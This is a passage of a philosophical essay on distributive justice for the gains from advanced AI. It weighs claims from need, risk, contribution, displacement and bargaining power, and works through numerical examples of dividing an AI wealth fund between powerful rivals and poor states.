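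Rawls gave the worst off a stronger kind of priority. His *difference principle* allows inequalities of income and wealth only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. No gain to Ben, however large, could justify leaving Amina worse off than she needed to be. Rawls also denied that people's power to threaten should determine their shares, as Otsuka notes in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (2025).

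The choice between these principles matters more as the gains grow. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) estimate that if world output reached 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, 5% of it could give everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year. That would bring everyone up to a generous threshold, so a supporter of sufficiency would have no complaint if a few owners kept the other 95%, but a supporter of equality would. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it may matter little whether an extremely rich state gives away 0.1% or 10% of its output, as long as it gives something. This is plausible if the aim is to meet basic needs, but not if inequality itself is the problem.

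### Claims that do not depend on need

Some people may have a moral claim on AI's gains whether or not they are poor. They may have borne a risk, contributed something to AI, or lost a job because of it. The table uses four imaginary people to compare these claims with need.

| Person | Need | Risk | Contribution | Lost job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village girl who has never heard of AI | Yes | Yes | Little or none | No |
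| Low-paid worker who labels training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
| Laid-off software engineer with savings | No | Yes | Yes, if developers trained AI on her code | Yes |
| Wealthy retired banker | No | Yes | Little, apart from taxes | No |

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan. If superintelligence might kill everyone, its developers expose her to that danger without her consent. Fairness then requires that she get a share of the benefits if things turn out well. She has to be compensated in the good outcome because nobody could compensate her if she were killed. Bostrom and colleagues generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people whom others put at risk, especially when those people could not be fully compensated after the harm.

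A payment that covers a person's expected loss must be pL/(1 − p), where p is the probability of catastrophe and L is the amount of money equivalent to what the person would lose. The formula divides by 1 − p because the person can collect only if the catastrophe does not happen. If L is $1 million, the payment is about $10,000 when p is 1% and about $111,000 when p is 10%.

These sums assume that money can make up for a risk of death, which many people would deny. They also depend on how we value a life. If we measured L by future earnings, an investment manager might collect hundreds of times as much as the girl. Equal payments would avoid this and would help her more because she has less, but the fund would still spend as much on the manager as on her. Bostrom and colleagues add that if innovators had to pay for all the risks they imposed but got no credit for the wider benefits of their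 work, they might abandon projects that would have been good for everyone.

Claims based on contribution depend on what people put in and what they have already received for it. As Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out, companies already pay wages, taxes and suppliers, so the question is whether these payments are fair. The data labeller may well have received too little, whereas a highly paid chip designer probably has not. Paying for data could favour people who are already well off. If a fund paid for each useful page of training text, a prolific professor would collect more than a farmer who had never published.

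Claims of this kind can also favour poor countries. Wiaterek and Snoeij describe a precedent in global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic resources for research in rich ones but, despite several international agreements, have usually not received the benefits, such as products for use in pandemics. Their complaint would be reasonable even if they were not poor, because they supplied something valuable and got little back.

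Workers whose jobs AI takes over have a different complaint, because they compare their position with what they had before rather than with what other people have. Suppose the software engineer's income falls from $120,000 to $60,000, while a farmer earns $1,000 both before and after. Compensating people in proportion to their losses would give the engineer money and the farmer nothing, although the engineer still earns sixty times as much. A call-centre worker in a poor country who lost her job would have claims based on both need and displacement, but she would get less than the engineer if the fund based payments only on the size of losses.

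It is not obvious that displaced workers deserve special treatment. New technologies have often destroyed jobs, and inventors have seldom had to compensate those who lost them. But the losses from AI could be unusually large. Bostrom and colleagues argue that extreme shifts in wealth are more likely during a transition to superintelligence than in ordinary times, partly because machines that replaced human labour could move income from wages to capital, which fewer people own. They also suggest treating redistribution as insurance. Nobody yet knows who will gain most from AI, and most people dislike large risks to their wealth, so most would benefit from agreeing now to share some of the gains. Such insurance could pay an investor who had backed the wrong company as well as a displaced worker. But most of the world's workers cannot take part in such an agreement today, and those who gain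 most will have less reason to join one later.

### What developers are entitled to keep

A developer might object that whoever makes something valuable has a right to receive the rewards and to keep others from using it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept part of this objection. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights also protects people's material interests in the scientific work they produce. If it is unfair for people to suffer from bad luck, it may be fair for them to gain from effort and skill. If people earn a return by contributing, those who contributed most should presumably get the most.

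They reject only the claim to *exclusive* benefit. A right to exclude others imposes a duty on everyone else, and it is hard to explain how one person could create such a duty just by inventing something, especially when many others contributed to the invention or have urgent claims of their own. Luck also plays a part in discovery, as when a stray Petri dish led to penicillin.

This reply seems strong against a developer who says that it owes nothing. A more moderate developer could agree that it owes something but claim that it has already given what it owes through taxes, wages and useful products, and the dispute would then be about the amount. Developers may also need to keep much of what they earn, because investors who expected no profit would fund less research and leave less to share. But this justifies only as much profit as it takes to keep the research going.

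### Duties to compatriots

A government might accept that the poor have a claim on its country's AI wealth and still think that its own poor come first. Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, gives a philosophical basis for something like this view. He argues that demands for economic equality arise only among people who share a state. A state forces its citizens to obey laws that shape their economic lives, and does so in their name, so it owes them a justification for large inequalities. On his account, these demands don't apply globally because no world government rules everyone in this way.

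Nagel does think foreigners have some claims. As *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* describes his view, people everywhere have humanitarian duties to meet one another's basic needs, but only up to a threshold. In effect, he supports sufficiency abroad and something closer to equality at home. Rawls also limited the duty to give foreign aid. He thought rich societies must help those that lack the means to maintain decent institutions, perhaps more with expertise than with money, but owe nothing further once every society has such institutions.

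The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies to Nagel, which hold that coercion extends beyond national borders. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel argue that no country can realistically refuse the rules of the World Trade Organization, because leaving would mean losing access to world markets. Arash Abizadeh points out that states use force against foreigners to keep them out. Defenders of Nagel's position can answer that these are different kinds of coercion and may not create the same duties. Stopping someone at a border, for instance, differs from writing the property laws she lives under.

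Restrictions on AI exports are a borderline case. They can limit what engineers in another country can build, but no one imposes them in those engineers' name, so under Nagel's theory they would probably not create a claim to equality. This result is uncomfortable because it lets a state owe less to the people it controls by never claiming to act for them. His view is more persuasive as a reason for a government to do extra for its own citizens than as a reason to do little for everyone else. Even if it is correct, all the humanitarian claims still hold, and it does not by itself show that helping the laid-off engineer should come before helping a hungry child abroad.

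### Whether markets would spread the gains anyway

If useful technologies spread on their own, deliberate sharing may be unnecessary. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that markets have already brought some consumer versions of AI to a great many people. They also accept that ordinary sales can satisfy people's claims when prices do not exclude many of them. For a patient with a smartphone, cheap medical advice from a company that wants her as a customer may be as good as free advice from a charity.

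But markets serve people who can pay. Companies have little reason to design AI for the problems of very poor customers, or to build data centres and power lines where they expect no profit. Wiaterek and Snoeij report that current incentives discourage companies from investing in poorer countries, which seem unprofitable and carry regulatory risks. New technology can also spread slowly. The forceps came into general use only after another inventor published a similar design in 1723, more than a century after the Chamberlens began using theirs.

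Even rapid diffusion would spread the use of AI more widely than its profits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite a warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI could reverse the gains developing countries have made by joining the world economy. A country that exports call-centre services, for example, might get excellent AI at low prices and still lose an important source of income.

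How much deliberate sharing is necessary therefore depends on the claim. If AI makes medicine and education cheap everywhere, many claims based on need will shrink, and a supporter of sufficiency might eventually be satisfied. These products could also partly compensate the girl in Azerbaijan for her risk, if they reach her village. Displaced workers, though, are harmed by AI's success in the market. The faster a cheap translation system spreads, the more translators lose their jobs.

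## Whether the power to threaten can support a claim of justice

People can have claims based on need, risk, contribution or lost work even if they can't threaten anyone. Some philosophers think bargaining power can also affect what is fair. If they are right, a rival that demands a share of AI's gains in return for restraint may be owed that share.

### The pianist and the trumpeter

In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Braithwaite (1955) tried to settle a small moral dispute with mathematics. Luke plays classical piano and his neighbour Matthew plays jazz trumpet. They want to practise at the same time, and each can hear the other. Each would most like to play alone, and would next prefer to listen while the other plays alone. Luke would rather have silence than have both play at once, and Matthew has the opposite preference.

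The table shows how much each man values each outcome. It uses the payoffs in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), converted to the common scale that Braithwaite proposed and multiplied to give whole numbers.

| What happens | Value to Luke | Value to Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 30 | 8 |
| Only Matthew plays | 15 | 36 |
| Neither plays | 5 | 0 |
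| Both play | 0 | 4 |

To find a fair division of the evenings, we first need to know what happens if the two men fail to agree. The mathematician John Nash modelled this in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Each side commits itself to carrying out a threat if talks fail, and chooses the one that most improves its position relative to the other's. If Luke threatens to stay silent, he ends up 5 ahead of Matthew if Matthew is silent too, and 21 behind if Matthew plays. If Luke threatens to play, he ends up 22 ahead or only 4 behind. Playing is his better threat, whatever Matthew does. It is also Matthew's better threat, by the same comparison, so if they fail to agree, both play, and Luke gets 0 and Matthew gets 4.

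Both men do better by taking turns. If Luke plays on a share x of the evenings and Matthew plays on the rest, Luke gets 15 + 15x on average and Matthew gets 36 − 28x. Their gains over both playing at once are 15 + 15x for Luke and 32 − 28x for Matthew. Braithwaite's solution makes these gains equal, which gives x = 17/43, so Luke plays on 17 of every 43 evenings and Matthew on 26.

Suppose instead that Matthew hated the noise as much as Luke does, so that both playing was worth 0 to each of them. On the same scale, Luke would then get 21 evenings and Matthew 22. The four extra evenings Matthew gets in the original case are his *threat advantage*, the extra share a party gains in bargaining because it can hurt the other more than it is hurt. He gets them because he can put up with a quarrel more easily, not because he needs more practice or plays better. If a failure to agree led to silence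 instead of noise, the same method would reverse the original result and give Luke 26 evenings and Matthew 17.

Other bargaining rules produce different shares from the same threats. Nash's rule maximises the product of the two men's gains. The philosopher David Gauthier's rule gives each man the same fraction of the largest gain he could hope for.

| Rule | Luke's share of evenings | Matthew's share of evenings |
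|---|---|---|
| Braithwaite | 40% | 60% |
| Gauthier | 36% | 64% |
| Nash | 7% | 93% |

All three rules give Matthew more than half, but each has drawbacks. Braithwaite has to compare the two men's satisfactions, and his common scale depends on a geometrical argument that neither neighbour has to find persuasive. Nash's rule needs no comparison but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it can leave someone worse off after new options that favour them become available. Even people who agree that bargaining power matters may therefore disagree greatly about how much it should count.

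### Rawls's objection

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls replied that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. A small change to the example supports him. Suppose Luke learns to ignore the trumpet while he plays, so that the noise is no worse for him than silence. With the scale unchanged, Braithwaite's method would then give him 22 evenings instead of 17. He would be better at holding out, but it is hard to see why he would deserve more time at the piano.

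Rawls's deeper objection is to the conditions under which people bargain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains it with John Locke's social contract, in which free and equal people agree to form a state while knowing their own sex, wealth and talents. Most of them might rationally give up their political rights to gain the benefits of a state, which would leave a small class of propertied men in charge. Everyone would be better off than without a state, but the terms would favour those who had the least to lose by refusing.

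Rawls therefore imagines people choosing principles behind a *veil of ignorance*, where they do not know their own class, sex, race or abilities, so the strong cannot use their strength to get better terms.

One objection to this remedy is that wages, trade treaties and many other ordinary arrangements reflect bargaining power, and we do not usually think that all of them are unjust. If morality is supposed to benefit everyone, it has to benefit the strong as well. Perhaps fair terms must then reflect their strength, because the strong would otherwise have no reason to accept those terms.

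A deal can benefit the strong without rewarding them for all their strength. Matthew gets 4 when both men play, and he would get 8 even if Luke played alone every evening. He therefore gains from any way of taking turns, including an equal split. The requirement that he benefit sets the minimum he must get to take part, but it does not entitle him to 26 evenings.

This answer does not help when the strong party would do better by fighting than under fair terms. Suppose a fair division of 100 is 50 each, but one side could secure 60 by refusing to cooperate. That side would lose 10 by accepting an equal share. Whether fair terms benefit it depends on what we compare them with. As Otsuka explains, Rawls measures mutual advantage against an equal division rather than against people's present holdings in an unjust society. On this measure, the party that could take 60 has no complaint about 50,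 because equality is the proper starting point.

Fisher and McClennen (2011), in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited*, examine a two-stage argument for unequal shares. People begin with equal shares because differences in talent are morally arbitrary. They then move to an unequal division if everyone gains, choosing the most equal division in which nobody could get more without someone else getting less. Suppose equality gives two people 30 each, and they could instead have either 40 and 50 or 35 and 90. Both alternatives are better for both people, so the argument selects the more equal one, 40 and 50. Fisher and McClennen think that rational self-interest justifies the second stage, and that the right model of bargaining for this stage does not rely on threat advantage.

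But self-interest cannot justify the first stage to someone who already has more than an equal share and can defend it. That person needs a moral reason to start from equality. One of the main disagreements between the two traditions that follow is whether a theory of justice can assume such a reason.

### Mutual advantage and impartiality

The philosopher Brian Barry drew the contrast in *Theories of Justice* (1989). The *mutual advantage* view holds that rules are just if self-interested people would all do better with them than without them. Thomas Hobbes gave an early version in the seventeenth century. He thought life without government would be a war of all against all, so everyone had reason to accept rules that kept the peace. Gauthier rebuilt this idea with modern bargaining theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

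Barry defended the view that justice is impartiality, so that just rules are those people could reasonably accept without giving special weight to their own position. Rawls's veil of ignorance is one way to work out those rules. On this view, bargaining power does not count, because people who cannot threaten anyone have as much reason to reject bad terms as people who can.

But impartiality need not lead to equal shares. Suppose Luke and Matthew choose a rule without knowing which of them they will be. The economist John Harsanyi thought people in this position should maximise the average benefit. They would then let Matthew play every evening, because his playing alone is worth 51 to the two men together and Luke's is worth only 38. If they cared most about the worst possible outcome, they would instead choose 21 evenings for Luke and 22 for Matthew, which leaves both equally satisfied.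 Harsanyi's reasoning gives Matthew even more than his threat did, but it does so because he enjoys playing so much rather than because he can endure a quarrel.

Mutual advantage explains better than impartiality why powerful people would obey the rules. If two states expect to deal with each other for many years, each may keep a promise today because it would lose more in later cooperation than it would gain by breaking the promise. Impartiality depends more on a desire to treat others fairly. Barry thought people often have this desire, but it would be optimistic to rely on it in a government with a decisive lead in AI.

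Defenders of mutual advantage can also point to evidence that self-interest sometimes produces fair shares. The philosopher Brian Skyrms simulated populations whose members repeatedly pair up to divide a good. Each demands a third, a half or two-thirds, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. Strategies that do well become more common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*, 62% of 10,000 trials with random starting populations ended with everyone demanding half. Those who demand two-thirds get nothing when they meet anyone who demands half or more, while two people who demand half each get it.

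In Skyrms's model, however, everyone has the same power, and failing to agree is equally bad for both sides. His results suggest that equals who need each other often learn to share equally, but they give little reason to expect the same between a leading AI state and a country with no data centres.

### Gauthier's limit on coercion

Gauthier thought that some kinds of power should not count in a bargain. He adapted a condition from Locke, usually called *the proviso*, which forbids a person to improve their own position by making others worse off than those others would have been in that person's absence. A bargain should start from what people have, minus any gains made by breaking this rule. A robber who threatens a shopkeeper cannot count the threat as something he brings to the deal.

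Gauthier supported the proviso with a story about masters and slaves, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose that slaves produce 100, receive 20 to live on, and cost their master 30 to guard, so that the master keeps 50. He offers to dismiss the guards if the slaves keep serving him voluntarily. An equal split of the 30 saved would leave the master with 65 and the slaves with 35, so both would gain. But once the guards have gone, the slaves could keep all 100, so they have no reason to hand over 65. Gauthier concluded that rational people will not reliably keep a bargain that starts from coercion, and that even self-interested people therefore have reason to respect the proviso.

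The argument is convincing if the master cannot bring back the guards. If he can rehire them within a day, the slaves may keep paying. Similarly, a state that keeps its cyberweapons after signing an agreement can renew its threat whenever payments stop. In these cases, the instability of coerced bargains does not protect the victims, so the case for the proviso must rest mainly on the moral premise that coercion is wrong.

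The proviso, if we accept it, rules out paying a state merely for not committing sabotage. Suppose a leader's AI is worth 100 and would do no harm to another state, which could destroy 40 of that value but would lose 5 itself. If the threat is binding and the two fail to agree, the leader ends up with 60 and the state with −5. An agreement saves the 45 that an attack would waste, and splitting this equally raises the state from −5 to 17.5. Under the proviso, however, bargaining starts with the leader at 100 and the state at 0, so they have nothing to bargain over and the state is owed nothing.

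The threat might not work. Nash assumed that parties can commit themselves to carrying out threats even when doing so would hurt them. A state that could not commit itself would gain nothing by attacking and would lose 5, so the leader could safely ignore its threat.

The case is different when the leader's AI would harm the potential saboteur. The state in the earlier sabotage example would lose 30 through domination but would accept 25 not to attack. The leader would gain by making this state worse off, so the proviso counts against the leader. The leader should remove the danger or, if money can make up for domination, pay the full 30. The state's moral claim is therefore larger than the 25 it would accept.

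| State's position | What its power to sabotage can obtain | What the leader owes under the proviso |
|---|---|---|
| Faces domination and can stop it by sabotage | At least 25 | 30, or an end to the danger |
| Faces domination but cannot sabotage anything | 0 | 30, or an end to the danger |
| Faces no harm and makes a binding threat | 17.5, if both sides gain equally | 0 |

The two states that face domination have the same claim, although only one can do anything to enforce it. The claim therefore comes from the danger that the leader creates.

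It will often be hard to tell whether the leader is making another country worse off. Growing richer while others stay as they are does not break the proviso, but taking over a neighbour's territory clearly does. An AI system that gave one state lasting military control over the others would probably break it too, even if that state never attacked them. A system that simply outsold foreign products is harder to classify. Those who lose customers are worse off, but so are the losers in any competitive market, and Gauthier did not intend to prohibit markets.

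### People who can neither harm nor contribute

The proviso forbids the strong from gaining by hurting people, but it does not require them to share what they gain by other means. If justice is mutual advantage, someone who can neither threaten the strong nor contribute anything useful may have no claim to a share. Philosophers call this the *vulnerability objection*.

David Hume described the problem in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures who lived among human beings but were too weak to resist them, or even to make them feel the effects of resentment. Hume thought that we would be obliged to treat these creatures humanely, but that justice would place no limits on us and they could own nothing. They might receive gifts, but could not complain of injustice if the gifts stopped. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit similarly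 leaves out some people with severe disabilities.

Automation could leave many more people in need and without bargaining power, since it can take workers' wages and weaken their strikes at the same time. On a simple version of the theory of justice as mutual advantage, a worker whom AI replaced completely would lose her claim to AI's gains just when she most needed them.

Allen Buchanan criticised this way of thinking in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990), arguing that people's basic rights do not depend on how useful or dangerous they are to others. He added that whether someone can contribute depends partly on the kind of economy they live in. A person who cannot read may be productive on a farm but unable to find office work. We therefore need principles of justice to judge the choice of an economy, and a theory that protects only contributors takes that choice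 for granted. This point applies strongly to AI, because if companies and governments choose technologies that make millions of workers unnecessary, it seems odd that this choice should also cancel the workers' claims.

Defenders of mutual advantage have offered several replies. In *Justice as Mutual Advantage and the Vulnerable* (2011), Peter Vanderschraaf denies that the theory must limit benefits to contributors. People who can contribute may follow a convention of helping those who cannot and refusing to cooperate with anyone who could help but does not.

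Suppose, for example, that able people each get 2 in every round of cooperation and 1 in every round without it. A convention requires each to spend 0.4 per round on people who cannot contribute, which leaves 1.6. Anyone who keeps the 0.4 gets 2 in that round, but the others then refuse to cooperate with them, so they get 1 in each later round. Helping means giving up 0.4 now to preserve 0.6 in every later round, which is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 40%. The vulnerable then receive support although they have offered nothing and threatened no one.

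The able would do still better under a convention that left out the vulnerable, since they would keep the whole 2. That convention can be just as stable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, repeated dealings of this kind have very many possible stable outcomes, and punishment can maintain bad norms as well as good ones. Vanderschraaf's reply shows that a society based on mutual advantage can protect the vulnerable, but not that a society that neglects them is unjust.

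Michael Moehler's version of the theory, in *Minimal Morality* (2018), adds a floor to Nash's solution. If Nash's rule would divide 10 units into 9 and 1, and the person getting 1 needs 3, a floor of 3 would change the division to 7 and 3, which would help a weak party to the bargain a great deal. But if the floor is justified because desperate people have little to lose by fighting, it does not protect desperate people who cannot fight, so a floor for everyone needs some other justification.

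Ken Binmore (2007) combines the two traditions. He argues that the fairness norms people use in daily life share the structure of Rawls's original position. When friends divide a chore, for example, they ask what they would agree to if they did not know who would get which part. This helps explain why people who think in terms of mutual advantage still care about what it is like to be badly off. In Binmore's theory, however, people must also have reason to keep an agreement without outside enforcement once they know who they are. If the strong would rather abandon it, asking what they would have chosen without that knowledge does not protect the weak.

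These replies weaken the claim that mutual advantage must exclude the vulnerable. But they all make the position of the vulnerable depend on which convention the able happen to follow, or on whether helping serves the interests of the able. People who think a starving child has a claim on others, whatever they prefer, will find that inadequate, and on this point impartiality seems more plausible.

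### A rival that stops racing

A rival asked to stop developing AI differs from a blackmailer because it would be giving up something that may have been worth having. If countries are generally entitled to develop useful technology, and one gives up that opportunity for everyone's safety, fairness is a reason to compensate it for what it loses. This claim rests on the sacrifice, so a country whose AI programme threatened nobody would have a similar claim if others asked it to stop.

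The rival's claim may be smaller than its bargaining power suggests. In the earlier example, the rival expected 20 from racing, and the leader would concede up to 40. Suppose the rival could have earned 12 of the 20 from a careful programme, and the other 8 depends on risks that endanger everyone. The rival has a reasonable claim to 12 for its lost opportunity, but not to the other 8, because it was not entitled to expose other people to catastrophe. Splitting the gains from bargaining equally would give it 30, and the last 10 would come only from the leader's wish to avoid a race.

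Paying the additional 8 could still be sensible, since it might prevent a disaster, but it would not satisfy a claim of justice.

The leader's own conduct matters too. If both countries stop, each gives something up and neither obviously owes the other much. If only the rival stops, the leader gains from that sacrifice and should presumably share more. A leader that was itself racing recklessly could not easily object that its rival's demands relied on dangerous behaviour.

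### A hungry population in revolt

Suppose a government earns 100 from AI while people in its capital go hungry. Food for them would cost 5. The hungry people blockade a data centre and, because the blockade is expensive, the government offers them 15.

We can test their claim by changing one fact at a time. If they could no longer block the data centre, they would still be hungry and still have a claim to the 5. If they had plenty of food but could still block it, they would lose their claim from need, though they might still get 15. An equally hungry village that is too remote to block anything has the same claim per person as the capital. This suggests that the claim comes from need and that the threat only makes the government listen.

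The protesters might have other claims. If the government seized their land to build the data centre, it owes them compensation under the proviso, possibly much more than the cost of food. They might also argue that citizens should share in national wealth even when nobody is hungry. Either argument could justify the full 15, but neither depends on how much damage a blockade causes.

Revolt may sometimes be the exercise of a right as well as a way to draw attention. Thomas Aquinas held that a person in extreme and urgent need may take what they need from another's property without committing theft. If he was right, hungry people who threaten to take food are threatening to do something they have a right to do. A saboteur who demands money to leave a harmless data centre alone has no such right. But Aquinas's justification covers taking necessary food more clearly than destroying equipment,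 and it ends when the people have enough to eat.

A revolt can also show the government that people are in need. People who risk arrest for food are probably not pretending to be hungry, so their protest is better evidence of need than a petition they could sign without risk. But the absence of protest is poor evidence that people have enough, because the hungriest may be too weak, scattered or frightened to take part. So a government that learned from the blockade how bad things were in the capital would have good reason to find out whether the village was hungry too.

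## One fund divided by threat, by need and by both

The hungry village had as strong a claim as the capital, but it had no data centre to block. Such cases are unlikely to be rare, because across the world AI's computing power and extreme poverty are mostly in different places. It therefore matters whether a fund is divided by need or by leverage.

### Where the computing power and the poverty are

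In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Its newer *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records to estimate where chips end up, puts 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

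The two estimates measure different things, so they do not show that the American share is shrinking. It may well be growing. A Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but it relies more on weaker chips.

China's total compute is hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that smuggled chips may make up roughly a third of China's compute. A leader estimating what a rival could gain by racing would therefore have to guess the rival's compute, one of the main inputs.

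Most other countries have very little compute. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the European Union has less than 5% of high-performance compute. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025), cites Oxford research finding that only 32 countries host the data centres that advanced AI development requires. More than 150 countries have none, and Africa and South America have almost none. There is also a gap in ordinary digital infrastructure. The United States has 20,000 times as many secure internet servers per person as low-income countries, according to the World Bank's *Compute*.

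Extreme poverty is concentrated in very different places. The World Bank's *Poverty* puts the number of people in extreme poverty at 811 million in 2026, down from around 2.3 billion in 1990. The United Nations' *No poverty*, which came out before the Bank's latest revision, gives 826 million. About 71% of those 826 million, or nearly 590 million people, live in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Radio Generation's *UN sounds alarm as 826 million people remain in extreme poverty worldwide*. Nairametrics' *World Bank projects Africa's per capita GDP growth at 1.8%* (2026) reports that the World Bank expects the region's poverty rate to fall slightly this year, to 47.8%, but that population growth is still pushing up the number of poor people.

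Global consumption has risen by 70% since 1990, but the extreme poor have seen little improvement, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*. So it would be risky to assume that growth from AI will reach them without a deliberate effort.

Compute is only a rough guide to threat capacity, and a lack of it is an even rougher guide to need. Australia, Italy and South Korea are rich, yet Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major AI chip clusters publicly known to be operating there. A poor state with no data centres might have nuclear weapons. An example can represent threat capacity and need separately by giving each recipient a participation minimum and a number of poor people.

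### Three ways to divide $100 billion

Suppose the leading AI state sets aside $100 billion of its gains every year. There are four possible recipients:

- A rival power has a participation minimum of $35 billion and no citizens in extreme poverty.
- A poorer state with nuclear weapons has a minimum of $10 billion and 40 million citizens in extreme poverty.
- Workers whom AI has displaced in the leading state have a minimum of $15 billion. They have lost income, but none of them is extremely poor.
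- A group of poor states can threaten nobody, so their minimum is zero. They have 600 million people in extreme poverty.

These figures are imaginary, although 600 million is close to the real number for sub-Saharan Africa. Each minimum is what the recipient could expect to get by racing, sabotage or revolt, as in the earlier bargaining examples. "Need" here means a simple rule under which only the extremely poor receive anything, and each of them gets the same amount where possible.

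The table shows what the fund pays under three rules, in billions of dollars.

| Recipient | Stability alone | Need alone | Need after the minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival power | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Nuclear-armed poorer state | 10 | 6.25 | 10 |
| Displaced workers | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Poor states without leverage | 0 | 93.75 | 40 |
| Kept by the leader | 40 | 0 | 0 |

If only stability counts, the leader pays the three minimums, which total $60 billion, and keeps the other $40 billion. It then has no reason to give any of that money to the poor states, since they cannot disrupt anything. If the rival settled for $25 billion, the leader would keep $50 billion and the poor states would be no better off.

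If only need counts, the fund divides $100 billion among 640 million people who live on less than $3 a day. Each gets about $156, or 43 cents a day. The rival and the displaced workers get nothing, and the nuclear-armed state gets $3.75 billion less than its minimum, so all three might now prefer disruption.

The third rule pays the minimums first and divides the remaining $40 billion by need. If the nuclear-armed state passes its whole $10 billion to its poor, they get $250 each. The $40 billion is too little to give that much to each of the 600 million in the other poor states, so the fund sends all of it to them. Each gets about $67, or 18 cents a day.

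Equally poor people therefore get very different amounts. Someone in the nuclear-armed state receives almost four times as much as someone in a state without leverage. If there were 10 million displaced workers, each would receive $1,500, more than twenty times as much, even though they started out far better off.

### When the payments help people without leverage

A poor person in a state without leverage gets about $90 less under the combined scheme than under need alone. She might still be better off with the combined scheme if the fund would probably collapse under need alone.

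Suppose that skipping all three stability payments leads, with probability q, to a conflict that wipes out the fund. Suppose also that making the payments removes this danger. Need alone is then worth $156.25 × (1 − q) to her on average, and the combined scheme is worth $66.67 for certain. The two are equal when

156.25 × (1 − q) = 66.67, so q = 1 − 66.67/156.25 ≈ 0.573.

She gains from the combined scheme only if the chance that the fund would collapse without the payments is above about 57%. If the chance were 30%, dividing the fund by need alone would be worth about $109 to her on average, well above the $67 she gets from the combined scheme. If it were 80%, dividing by need alone would be worth only $31.

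Once the leader has committed the whole $100 billion, the stability payments cost it nothing, because they come out of the poor's share, and they protect the rest of its AI wealth from conflict. It would therefore favour the payments at any risk of collapse above zero, while poor people in the states without leverage would lose from them if the risk were below 57%. A leader that says it must placate the powerful for the sake of the poor could be right, but it has a strong interest in overstating the danger.

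The 57% break-even point is also calculated for making or refusing all three payments together. A fund could instead refuse one claimant and pay the others, which would lower the break-even point because refusing one claimant frees less money.

| Payment refused | Left for need ($bn) | Each poor person without leverage | Break-even chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed state's 10 | 50 | $78 | 15% |
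| Displaced workers' 15 | 55 | $92 | 27% |
| Rival's 35 | 75 | $125 | 47% |
| All three | 100 | $156 | 57% |

Refusing the nuclear-armed state saves the least money, because the fund would still owe help to that state's 40 million poor people, and about $3 billion would go there anyway. If refusing the state carried a 20% risk of collapse, paying it would leave poor people elsewhere better off.

Paying the workers would help the poor abroad only if refusing them carried a risk above 27%. If the risk were 10%, refusal would be worth about $83 on average to each poor person, compared with $67 if the workers were paid. The workers might still have a moral claim because they lost their jobs, but the fund could not say it was paying them to help the poor.

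### Changing the assumptions

The next table returns to the choice between paying all three claimants and paying none, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Break-even chance of collapse |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| None of the nuclear-armed state's money reaches its poor | 60% |
| The fund has a 20% chance of collapse even with the payments | 66% |
| A collapse destroys only three-quarters of the fund | 76% |
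| A collapse also costs each poor person $100 | 35% |
| The fund is $200 billion and the minimums stay the same | 25% |
| The risk returns every year for ten years, and a collapse is permanent | 16% a year |

If the nuclear-armed state's government spends its $10 billion on the army, its 40 million poor are no better off. The fund must then divide the remaining $40 billion among all 640 million poor people, which gives each $62.50. This assumes the fund can bypass the government, for example by paying people directly. The effect on the other poor states is small, but each poor person in the nuclear-armed state gets $62.50 instead of $250.

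The government can avoid this result by passing on about 27% of the $10 billion to its poor, who then get the same $67 as everyone else. Passing on more than that helps them but makes no difference to poor people elsewhere.

The payments might not work, because a rival could take the money and race anyway, or a group that nobody thought to pay could attack. If the fund still has a 20% chance of collapse after the payments, the combined scheme is worth only about $53 to each person in the states without leverage. The payments then have to prevent more danger to be worthwhile.

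Sabotage might destroy some data centres and leave the rest running. If a quarter of the fund survives a collapse and still goes to the poor, the break-even probability rises to 76%. If disruption would destroy less than about 57% of the fund, the poor would do better if the fund accepted the damage and gave them what was left, even if disruption were certain.

**Harm beyond the fund.** A conflict between great powers could also raise food prices, interrupt trade or kill people in countries that took no part. If the conflict would cost each poor person $100 on top of the lost grant, the break-even point falls to 35%. With a loss equivalent to $10,000 each, it falls below 1%.

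This is probably the most important assumption. With a loss of $10,000, these people would be better off under stability alone, even though it pays them nothing, than under need alone once the risk from skipping the payments passed about 1.5%. Someone who thinks an AI race could cause a global catastrophe will therefore find the case for stability payments much stronger than the 57% indicates. But they would have no reason to prefer stability alone to the combined scheme, which prevents the same conflict and also gives the poor $67 each.

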